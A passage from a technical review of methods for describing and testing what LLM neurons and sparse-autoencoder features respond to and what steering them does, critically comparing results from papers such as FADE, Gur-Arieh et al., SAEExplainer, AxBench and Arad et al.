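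However, the explainer in this test based its descriptions on the effects of steering, not on activating text. It received ten prompts and the tokens whose probability rose most under steering, and summarised what the feature promotes. The experiment shows that one can often describe a feature's output side, but it doesn't test whether an input-side label predicts that output.

Paulo and colleagues compare how well each side of the same feature can be described. For SAE features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, they plotted the fuzzing score of the label from activating text against the intervention score of the description from steering. They report a slight negative correlation but give no coefficient in the text. This is weak evidence for a general trade-off between the two sides, because the comparison uses fuzzing and not detection, and other layers show little correlation. In early layers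 this is because the intervention scores are all low, while in layer 41 the researchers call the reasons less clear. The fuzzing scores may also have problems. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) deals with cues in such test data that a scorer could use instead of the description, although it did not show that these cues change the ranking of descriptions.

The result does suggest that a low fuzzing score is no reason to give up on a feature. Feature 157 of the layer 32 SAE makes the model write words about reputation. Its label from activating text has a detection score of only 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The score is low because the contexts in which such words are likely to come next have no simple description.

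### Four scores for one label

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) used steering to test labels taken from activating text. They designed the four scores that Golimblevskaia and colleagues later used for WeightLens: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

To measure a description's clarity, the researchers have GPT-4o mini write texts from it, then compare the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary text. Clarity is $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the share of pairs of one generated and one ordinary text in which the generated text has the higher activation. It is 0 if neither kind of text tends to have the higher activation and 1 if the activations separate the two kinds completely. The absolute value allows for neurons that encode a concept with negative activations.

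Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text. GPT-4o mini rates 500 texts by whether they express the described concept, and another 500 if fewer than 15 of the first batch do. The researchers drop partial matches.

Purity uses the same rated texts but asks whether the concept accounts for the strongest activations. It is the average precision,

$$\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall if one counts every text above the $j$-th highest activation level as a match. Suppose four texts have activations of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the first and third fit the description. Of the four pairs of a fitting and a non-fitting text, three have the higher activation on the fitting one, so responsiveness is |2 × 0.75 − 1| = 0.5. Going down the list, precision is 1 at the first fitting text and 2/3 at the second, so purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83.

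The scores can differ widely on real neurons. Choi and colleagues' label for neuron 5183 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The label scored 0.77 on simulation and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero because the neuron also fires on "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in code.

For faithfulness, the model continues 50 random texts for 30 tokens each while the researchers multiply the activation by factors of −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50, and GPT-4o mini rates whether the concept appears in the continuations. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept with the activation at zero, and $R_{max}$ the highest share at any factor, then

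$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

If the concept appears in 10% of the continuations at zero and in 28% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2.

Puri and colleagues applied the scores to units in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE here has 16,000 features.

| Unit | Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
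| Neurons | activating text | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| SAE features | activating text (Neuronpedia) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| SAE features | ten top tokens from vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The labels describe the text that activates a neuron moderately well, but steering a neuron almost never made the model write about the concept in its label. Neurons in layers 3, 12 and 25 scored no higher than 0.03 on this steering test. For SAE features, the labels weakly predict the effects of steering. A list of the tokens a feature promotes predicts those effects better but scores lower on clarity and responsiveness.

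Puri and colleagues tested faithfulness only for descriptions whose clarity and responsiveness were both at least 0.5, so bad input-side labels are probably not the main reason for the low values. The comparison between neurons and features is less reliable. For an SAE feature, they multiplied the highest activation they had observed in natural text. For a neuron, they multiplied whatever activation it had on the random text. That activation is probably small for most neurons, so multiplying it by 50 may still have little effect. The figure of 0.01 may therefore depend as much on the strength of the steering as on the labels.

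The paper also points out that the score handles inhibitory neurons badly. A neuron that suppresses a rare concept can at most reduce its appearance from almost never to never, and the formula doesn't count that change. Another limitation is that the evaluation didn't check whether steered text was still grammatical or made sense.

Labels that better described what activates an SAE feature did not better describe what the feature does, at least in Puri and colleagues' setup. Putting 20 worked examples in the explainer's prompt instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81, but faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Using GPT-4o as the explainer instead of Llama 3.1 8B raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 and left faithfulness at 0.17.

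### More precise labels, stronger steering

Vague wording might explain part of the problem, and Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tested labels in a more precise language. Their descriptions consist of a few building blocks: an exact string, a word in all its forms, a category of meaning, and a context in which the rest applies. A feature that fires on times of day before "p.m." becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. They compared these labels with two kinds of ordinary ones, which GPT-4o mini wrote either from 5 excerpts with an activation beside every token or from 20 excerpts with the activating words highlighted. The test covered 100 SAE features in each layer. For Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE of 16,000 features per layer, the averages were:

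| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from 5 excerpts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary, from 20 excerpts | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Semantic regex | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

The semantic regexes matched the better ordinary labels on clarity but scored lower on faithfulness, and the same was true for a larger SAE on Gemma and one on GPT-2 Small. So making a label more exact about the activating text did not make it more accurate about the output. However, ordinary labels from 20 excerpts beat those from 5 on both clarity and faithfulness for all three SAEs, which doesn't fit the flat results of Puri and colleagues. Improving an input-side label may sometimes help it describe the output side, but not reliably.

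Faithfulness is much higher here than the 0.21 in the earlier table, but the difference may have little to do with the labels. Boggust and colleagues used features from every layer and multiplied activations by up to 100 instead of 50. Unlike Paulo and colleagues, neither team matched intervention strength across features, so stronger steering could have raised the scores by making the model repeat words the feature promotes. Boggust and colleagues also used only 10 random texts per feature. Because the score is the best result over several factors, one continuation that matches the label by chance can add about 0.1.

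Faithfulness also varied widely between features, with a standard deviation between 0.40 and 0.46 in every condition. For a score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.49, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.50, which occurs only if every feature scores exactly 0 or 1. Boggust and colleagues found 0.46 for the ordinary labels from 20 excerpts, so most features must have scored close to 0 or 1. Steering made the model write about the concept in the label nearly every time for roughly half of the features, and hardly ever for the rest.

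## Which kind of description does better on which test?

Puri et al. and Boggust et al. tested labels by steering, but most of those labels came from activating text. Finding out whether output-side descriptions do better requires testing both kinds in the same way on the same units. Gur-Arieh et al. did this for descriptions from activating text, vocabulary projection and TokenChange, which ranks tokens by how much clamping the unit's activation changes their logits.

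They drew the units at random from four models. In three of the models, the units were SAE features, 40 per layer from each SAE, covering both the residual stream and the MLP layers. That gave 4,160 features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 Small. The units from the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were neurons, 80 from each of its 32 layers, or 2,560 in all.

For the SAE features, the labels based on activating text came from Neuronpedia. For the neurons, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write labels from activating examples that Choi and colleagues had collected. The researchers also tested Choi and colleagues' own labels, each of which was the best-scoring of many attempts.

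### The input test

Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones that should not. The researchers run all ten through the model and note the highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if the average over the activating sentences is larger than the average over the neutral ones:

$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}.$$

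If a feature reaches 6, 0, 3, 0 and 1 on the activating sentences and stays at 0 on the neutral ones, the averages are 2 and 0, so the description passes. It would also pass with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, because a difference of any size counts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify how features behave. The test is also lenient toward broad descriptions, as detection on random sentences is, because the instructions ask for neutral sentences unrelated to the description.

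An unrelated description is more likely to pass the input test for a neuron than for an SAE feature. A feature's activation is exactly zero on most text, so ten unrelated sentences will often produce two averages of zero, and a tie counts as a failure. A neuron's activation is hardly ever exactly zero, so one average will almost always be higher than the other, and an unrelated description should pass about half the time. The paper gives no baseline for this test, so the 50% is an estimate, but the difference means that the input scores of neurons and features aren't directly comparable.

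### The output test

The output test checks whether a judge can match a description to the text that the model writes under steering:

1. Clamp the unit's activation at every token while the model continues three openings ("The explanation is simple:", "I think" and "We") for up to 25 tokens each.
2. Repeat this with four clamping values, two positive and two negative, chosen so that the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions averages 0.25 or 0.5. This produces 12 texts.
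3. Produce 12 texts in the same way for each of two other units, picked at random.
4. Show a language model the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set fits.

The description passes if the judge picks the right set, so a judge guessing at random would be right one time in three. The first version of the paper lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The later version lists GPT-4o mini, which the researchers say they chose to save money. The main scores are the same in both versions.

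One feature had the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive clamping values, the model wrote about a contagious epidemic, a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative values, it wrote about films from the 1990s and the price of a job, which are unrelated to the description. Half of the text the judge reads comes from negative values, but an SAE feature's activation never goes below zero in normal use.

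Nothing in the judge's instructions concerns direction either, so a description that confuses what a feature promotes with what it suppresses can still pass.

To check the language model judge, the researchers gave three graduate students the same task for 100 SAE features. The model did better than the students, probably because the task involves spotting small changes across 36 short texts. Separately, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features directly. They too preferred labels from activating text on the input side and labels from projection on the output side, though projection's lead was smaller than in the automatic test.

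### Allowing for lucky guesses

Labels from activating text passed the output test for 49.2% of the residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B. This sounds as if the judge recognised the feature about half the time, but many of those passes were guesses. Suppose the judge recognises the right set in a share $k$ of cases and guesses evenly among the three sets in the rest. The pass rate $p$ is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{3p-1}{2}.$$

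For $p = 0.492$ this gives $k = 0.238$. Out of 100 features, the judge recognises about 24 and guesses on the other 76. About 25 of those guesses are right, which makes 49 passes.

The correction is rough, because a judge who can rule out one set and then guesses between the other two would pass half the time without recognising the feature. But it puts the scores on a scale where random guessing scores zero, which matters most for the neurons, whose uncorrected scores are close to one third.

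### Results for neurons

The table gives the pass rates for the 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also gives corrected values, calculated from the paper's scores, that assume a chance level of 50% on the input test and 33.3% on the output test. The last two rows are for combined descriptions.

| Description from | Input, % | Input, corrected | Output, % | Output, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
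| Activating text | 85.6 | 71 | 36.9 | 5 |
| Activating text, best of many attempts (Choi) | 89.8 | 80 | 39.0 | 9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 42 | 45.8 | 19 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 48 | 43.8 | 16 |
| All evidence given to one explainer | 86.2 | 72 | 41.8 | 13 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 70 | 44.6 | 17 |

Labels from activating text work well for their original purpose, but they let the judge recognise the steered text for only about one neuron in twenty. The 95% confidence interval on the pass rate is ±1.9 points, so the corrected figure is between 2% and 8%. Vocabulary projection does better, at 16% to 22%, a difference well beyond the margin of error.

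Still, even the best method scored a poor 19%. For about four neurons in five, no kind of description helped the judge do better than guessing. The descriptions may be bad, or steering a single neuron may often produce text with no recognisable theme, in which case even a perfect description would fail.

Choi's more elaborate procedure raised the input score by 4 points and the output score by 2, though the output gain is within the margin of error. Puri and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used better explainers for SAE features.

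### Results for SAE features

| SAE features of | Input: activating text | Input: projection | Input: TokenChange | Output: activating text | Output: projection | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
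| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that, across all models and feature types, activating text does better on the input test and the output-side methods do better on the output test. The claim about the input test holds in every row, but the claim about the output test is too strong. Vocabulary projection clearly beats activating text for the neurons and for Gemma's residual-stream features, but it is clearly worse, by 7.6 points, for Llama's residual-stream features. In the other four rows the confidence intervals overlap. TokenChange clearly beats activating text for the neurons and for both kinds of Gemma feature, and it is never clearly worse.

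For Llama's residual-stream features, labels from activating text passed the input test only 30% of the time, yet their corrected output score was 58%, the highest for such labels in the study. One likely reason is that a vague label can still pass the output test. It can miss the exact words that trigger a feature but name the topic well enough to pick the right set of texts out of three.

Output scores are lower for MLP features than for residual-stream features. The researchers suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. However, the clamping values already equalise, on average, how far the next-token probabilities move. It seems more likely that the changes from MLP features are equally large but harder to recognise.

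In a small side experiment, projecting an SAE feature's decoder column onto the vocabulary did at least as well on the input test as projecting its encoder row. The decoder columns passed 27% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 14% for the encoder rows, and 29% compared with 25% in GPT-2 Small. One might expect the encoder row to predict activating text better, because it sets the feature's activation, while the decoder column is the output side. The samples were 64 and 24 features, so the difference could be noise.

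### Combining both kinds of evidence

If each kind of description covers one side, a description that draws on both should do well on both tests. The researchers tried three ways of combining the evidence. In pooling, one explainer model receives the activating examples and the token lists together and writes a single description. Joining puts the three finished descriptions one after another. The third method, having a language model summarise the three descriptions, did worse on everything.

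For each test, the table compares the best single method with the better way of combining methods, which is generally pooling on the input test and joining on the output test.

| Units | Input: best single | Input: pooled | Output: best single | Output: joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 66.6 | 56.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 55.7 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 36.0 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
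| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 62.7 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.4 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 39.7 | 50.2 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 89.8 | 86.2 | 45.8 | 44.6 |

Pooling raised input-test scores by 5 to 16 points for every kind of SAE feature. Joining raised output-test scores by about 10 points for Gemma and by little or nothing elsewhere. For neurons, no combination beat the best single method on either test. The blog version of the paper says an ensemble of all three methods beats every individual method on both tests, which is true of the Gemma features but not of the neurons.

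For Gemma's residual-stream features, most of the gain on the output test came from having two sources of output-side evidence. An explainer that received only the two token lists, with no activating text, scored 63.0. Adding the activating text raised this to 64.9, a difference within the margin of error. Combining input-side and output-side evidence clearly helped on the input test, where adding TokenChange's tokens to the activating examples raised the score from 56.6 to 67.0. The tokens that a feature promotes evidently contain clues about what activates it, at least in Gemma.

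No way of combining descriptions was best on both tests. Joined descriptions of Gemma's MLP features scored 49.9 on the output test but 31.6 on the input test, far below the 50.4 for activating text alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word, while a concise one is easier to match to steered text. This is puzzling because joined descriptions should be longer than pooled ones: they contain three descriptions, while the instructions for pooling ask for one or two sentences. Another possible reason for the low input score is that a pooled description states what triggers the feature and what it does once triggered, whereas a joined one leaves the writer to work out which part is the trigger. If the writer picks the wrong part, the sentences won't activate the feature.

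They also found that the output-side and combined methods are sensitive to the wording of the explainer's instructions, so a better prompt might raise these scores.

### How often the two descriptions agree

The researchers also compared the descriptions by hand for 100 random SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. They sorted the features by how the description from activating text related to the description from vocabulary projection.

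| Relation | Share | Example: label from activating text | Example: description from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | genres of storytelling, particularly horror, drama and fantasy | themes and genres in storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
| Composition: each covers a different part of the feature's role | 23% | political events and milestones | measures of time, such as days, weeks and months |
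| Abstraction: the projection is more general | 23% | bird species and wildlife activities | birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% | notable locations, organisations or events | self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

Feature 5635 is a clear example of composition. The abstraction example is less convincing, because birdwatching is hardly a broader idea than bird species and wildlife, and another reader might well have put that feature under "similar". The "different" label for feature 1450 may partly reflect a bad description, since the one from TokenChange was probably more accurate.

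The 41% comes from 100 features, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The researchers also considered only descriptions that passed both tests, which favours features whose two sides agree. A description from projection can pass the input test only if the tokens that the feature promotes also help to activate it. The share of "similar" pairs is therefore probably lower among all features. The output test adds little to this selection effect, since for Gemma's MLP features most passes by labels from activating text happened by chance.

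Nobody did the same sorting for neurons, so these shares apply only to SAE features of one small model.

### Waking features that never fire

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that "dead" features, which have no known activating text, account for up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs. Prompts they built from output-side evidence activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried and 9% of the dead MLP features.

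Sentences that Gemini wrote from the descriptions account for only 70 of the 576 dead features that activated, or 12%. Prompts made directly from the token lists, mostly with a single token each, account for the rest. This makes sense if many dead features respond to rare words that did not appear in the original search.

For feature 64628 in a layer 23 residual-stream SAE, though, the description from projection matched both the feature's input and its effect on the output. The description was about gaming, players and game mechanics. A prompt about "Player Agency" and branching stories activated the feature, and when the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model wrote about game tutorials, game updates and looking for new friends to play with.

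The experiment has no control that tests the same number of random tokens on the same features, so we can't tell how much the output side contributed. "Dead" here means only that a feature had no activations in Neuronpedia's sample. A feature that responds to one isolated word in an artificial prompt may still have no role in how the model processes ordinary text.

### Training an explainer on activations

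The methods discussed so far vary the evidence given to a fixed explainer. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained the explainer, with a reward based only on activations, and then ran both of Gur-Arieh's tests. The two tests can show whether training on the input side also improves descriptions on the output side.

The explainer is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study. It receives no text about the feature. The researchers add the feature's decoder column to the explainer's residual stream at a placeholder word, rescaled to the length of the vector already there, and the explainer writes a description. Training has three stages:

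1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features.
2. For 5,000 or 10,000 further features, it writes six descriptions each. Another language model writes four short texts from every description, and the highest activation on any of them is the description's score. The researchers pair the best description with a plausible one whose score is at least 15% lower. They then use direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
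3. The improved explainer writes new descriptions, and the preference training runs once more.

This design mixes the input and output sides. The explainer is given only the feature's decoder column, which is its output side, but the reward depends only on what activates the feature.

The gain on the input side is easy to see in individual features. One feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2 9B had a Neuronpedia label about web development and programming instructions, but text written from that label did not activate it at all. The trained explainer described the feature as references to the Dart programming language and its core library. Text written from this description activated the feature more strongly than anything in Neuronpedia's cache.

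He and colleagues tested 300 held-out features in each of two layers of three models, using GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluator. The scores below are pass rates in percent. "Default" means Neuronpedia's standard labels, written by GPT-4o mini, and "GPT-5" means labels that GPT-5 wrote from Neuronpedia's activating text.

| Model and layer | Input: default | Input: GPT-5 | Input: SAEExplainer | Output: default | Output: GPT-5 | Output: SAEExplainer |
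|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 20 | 62.7 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 31 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 15 | 49.0 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 25 | 56.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B, 10 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B, 22 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 38.3 |
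| Average | 57.3 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o mini to write descriptions from activating text raised the average input score by 13 points and the output score by 3. SAEExplainer scored 3 points above GPT-5 on the input test and almost 5 above it on the output test. In layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the two were level on the input test, but SAEExplainer was nearly 8 points ahead on the output test. Something other than more accurate descriptions of triggers must have helped it there, and the decoder column is the obvious candidate.

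The column can't be the whole explanation, though. Activation Oracles, an earlier explainer that also reads internal vectors directly, averaged 60.2 on the output test, about the same as the default labels. Training on activations seems to improve scores. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, the first round of preference training raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5 (about 7.5 after correcting for guessing). He and colleagues give no confidence interval for these gains. The finished explainer beat the default labels by 6.7 points on the same layer's output test, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.7, so a gain of 5 points could easily be noise.

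So training on the input side probably helped the output side too, by about a third as much as it helped the input side. It didn't help in layer 22 of Gemma-2 27B, where SAEExplainer scored 38.3 on the output test, slightly below GPT-5 and close to the 33.3 expected from guessing.

There are also signs that selecting harder for activation lowers the output score. The researchers had the explainer write 2, 6 or 10 descriptions per feature and kept the one with the highest activation. With more descriptions to choose from, the chosen description's texts activated the feature more reliably, but the output score fell each time. They think that always choosing the highest activation favours narrow descriptions with specific trigger words, which lose the broader theme that shows up in steered text. The paper doesn't include training the same explainer on the output test, an experiment that would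 separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the evidence.

In Gemma-2 9B, SAEExplainer's output score was lowest at layer 37 of 42, although its input score stayed above 80% in the later layers. By contrast, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in smaller models, descriptions from vocabulary projection, which reads the output weights, predicted steered text better in later layers. Vocabulary projection may therefore work best in the layers where an activation-trained explainer does worst on the output test, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same features.

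## Which neurons or features are worth steering?

To make a language model talk about a concept, an engineer could search a database for a feature whose label names the concept and amplify it. But labels based on the text that activates a feature are poor predictors of what steering it does, so amplifying the feature may have a different effect or very little effect. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with simpler ways of controlling a model.

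### A benchmark for steering

AxBench covers two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 SAE feature labels from Neuronpedia and treated each as a concept. Every method has to make the model include the concept in its answers to ten everyday instructions. The SAE method does this by adding the labelled feature's decoder column to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues use five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the score.

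A language model judges each answer on three points and gives 0, 1 or 2 for each: whether the answer contains the concept ($c$), whether it relates to the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat one word.

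The benchmark also tests detection, which is how well each method distinguishes texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
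| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction from examples, for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | subtracts the average vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled feature | uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, best detector | uses the feature that best separates example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | learns the direction that best separates example texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |

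The labelled features steered far worse than a prompt. The method in the row below them picks the feature whose activation best separates 144 texts, half with the concept and half without. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe, which doesn't use an SAE, detects concepts almost as well as the best method in the table but steers worse than either SAE method.

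Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's labels, which often name single tokens and miss broader themes. Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, though. If a label describes its feature badly, picking the best detector should find a more suitable feature and raise the steering score.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, for several tasks and steering methods, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set to steer with. SAEs often split one concept among several similar features, and the paper suggests adding these near neighbours to the set.

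### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose choosing features by a quick test of what each one does. They use vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder column promotes most, then compute two scores from this list, $\ell$.

The input score compares the list with activating text. For each feature, the researchers take between 20 and 100 excerpts from Neuronpedia and note the token in each excerpt where the activation is highest. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that are on the list:

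$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score comes from steering. The researchers run the model on the opening "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the most active feature at that point. They then look for the listed token that the model now ranks highest. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

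$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

The rank factor hardly ever matters. A token at rank $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$, so its probability is already close to zero by the time the factor drops noticeably below 1. A neutral opening also makes most listed tokens very unlikely to begin with, so the output score is roughly the probability that the model's next token is on the list.

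If the token list contains only "war", the toy neuron's input score is 0 because the neuron fires on "trade". Setting its activation to 2 on the stream (0, 1, 0) raises the probability of "war" by 0.63, which is the neuron's output score if we leave out the rank factor.

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features from Gemma-2 2B, steered on the opening "She saw a".

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
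|---|---|---|
| Top of the token list | "PRIMARY", "Primary", "primary" | "hair", "Hair", "hairs" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text under moderate steering | a teacher who teaches a woman's son | a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess |
| Text under strong steering | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

The first feature is active on the word "primary". Steering it makes the model write "school" rather than "primary", as though "primary" had been the last word of the text. The second feature promotes "hair" but is not active on it.

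Arad and colleagues mark the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. I doubt this, because a teacher fits well with "primary school". The feature probably affects the output through words that aren't on its list. A low output score can therefore mean either that the feature does nothing or that vocabulary projection lists the wrong tokens for it.

The input score has a similar weakness, because it depends on the decoder column as well as on the activating text. It measures whether a feature fires on the tokens it promotes, so a feature with an input score of zero can still have a clear trigger, as the toy neuron does.

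### Early and late layers

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using SAEs with 16,000 features on the residual stream. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern is reversed. In the layers between, both scores are low. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores also rose with depth.

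Few features score high on both. In a plot of one score against the other, most points lie close to one of the axes. The exceptions are worth a look because the output score rates them too highly:

| Layer and feature | Input score | Output score | Top token | What the steered model repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6824 | 0.91 | 0.13 | have | been |
| 13, 9105 | 0.78 | 0.39 | entered | into |
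| 18, 6820 | 0.87 | 0.22 | contact | lenses |
| 20, 448 | 0.87 | 0.30 | missions | statement |

These behave like the "primary" feature, since the model continues from the word instead of writing it. They get a decent output score only because the continuation is also on the list, further down. Steering feature 6820 to get more text about contacting people produces text about lenses.

Arad and colleagues checked whether this holds more widely by measuring the pointwise mutual information between each steered token and the top token on the feature's list. This measure is zero when two words occur together as often as expected by chance and positive when they occur together more often. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that usually accompany the top token, whatever their output score. Features with a high output score and a low input score mostly produced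 the top token itself. They compared only 100 to 200 pairs of words per model, but the results suggest choosing features with a high output score and a low input score.

### Is the steering test circular?

For their main test, Arad and colleagues steered each feature on 50 neutral openings, generated 20 tokens for each, and counted how many were on the feature's list. Across all features, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6 listed tokens per text. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

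The output score and the test measure nearly the same thing. The score is the probability of the listed tokens after steering, and the test counts those tokens in steered text. The test's 50 openings even include the score's prompt, "In my experience,". The test does show that a single step on one prompt, with very strong steering, predicts what happens over longer texts at strengths that keep the text readable, which is useful for saving computation. But it can't show that the features steer toward anything a person would want, because a feature with a meaningless list would pass if the model produced those tokens.

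Part of the gain also comes from leaving out early layers. In the later layers (16 to 25 of the smaller model and 24 to 41 of the larger), the average was already about 0.8 without any filter.

### The gain on AxBench

AxBench avoids this circularity because its judge checks for the concept in the feature's label and isn't given the token list. Arad and colleagues evaluated their features on AxBench at layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B, dropping features whose output score fell below a threshold.

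| Lowest output score allowed | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE score published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is about right if we compare the strictest filter with the published scores. Applying that filter to their own features raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 but only 1.2 at layer 31, where most of the apparent gain was present before filtering.

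Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because language models, such as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge they used, are unstable judges. Another reason is the order of calculation. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three component scores for each answer and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues average each component over the five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept (0, 2, 2). Both get 0 under AxBench's method, but averaging first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score, so the new figures aren't comparable with the published scores of other methods.

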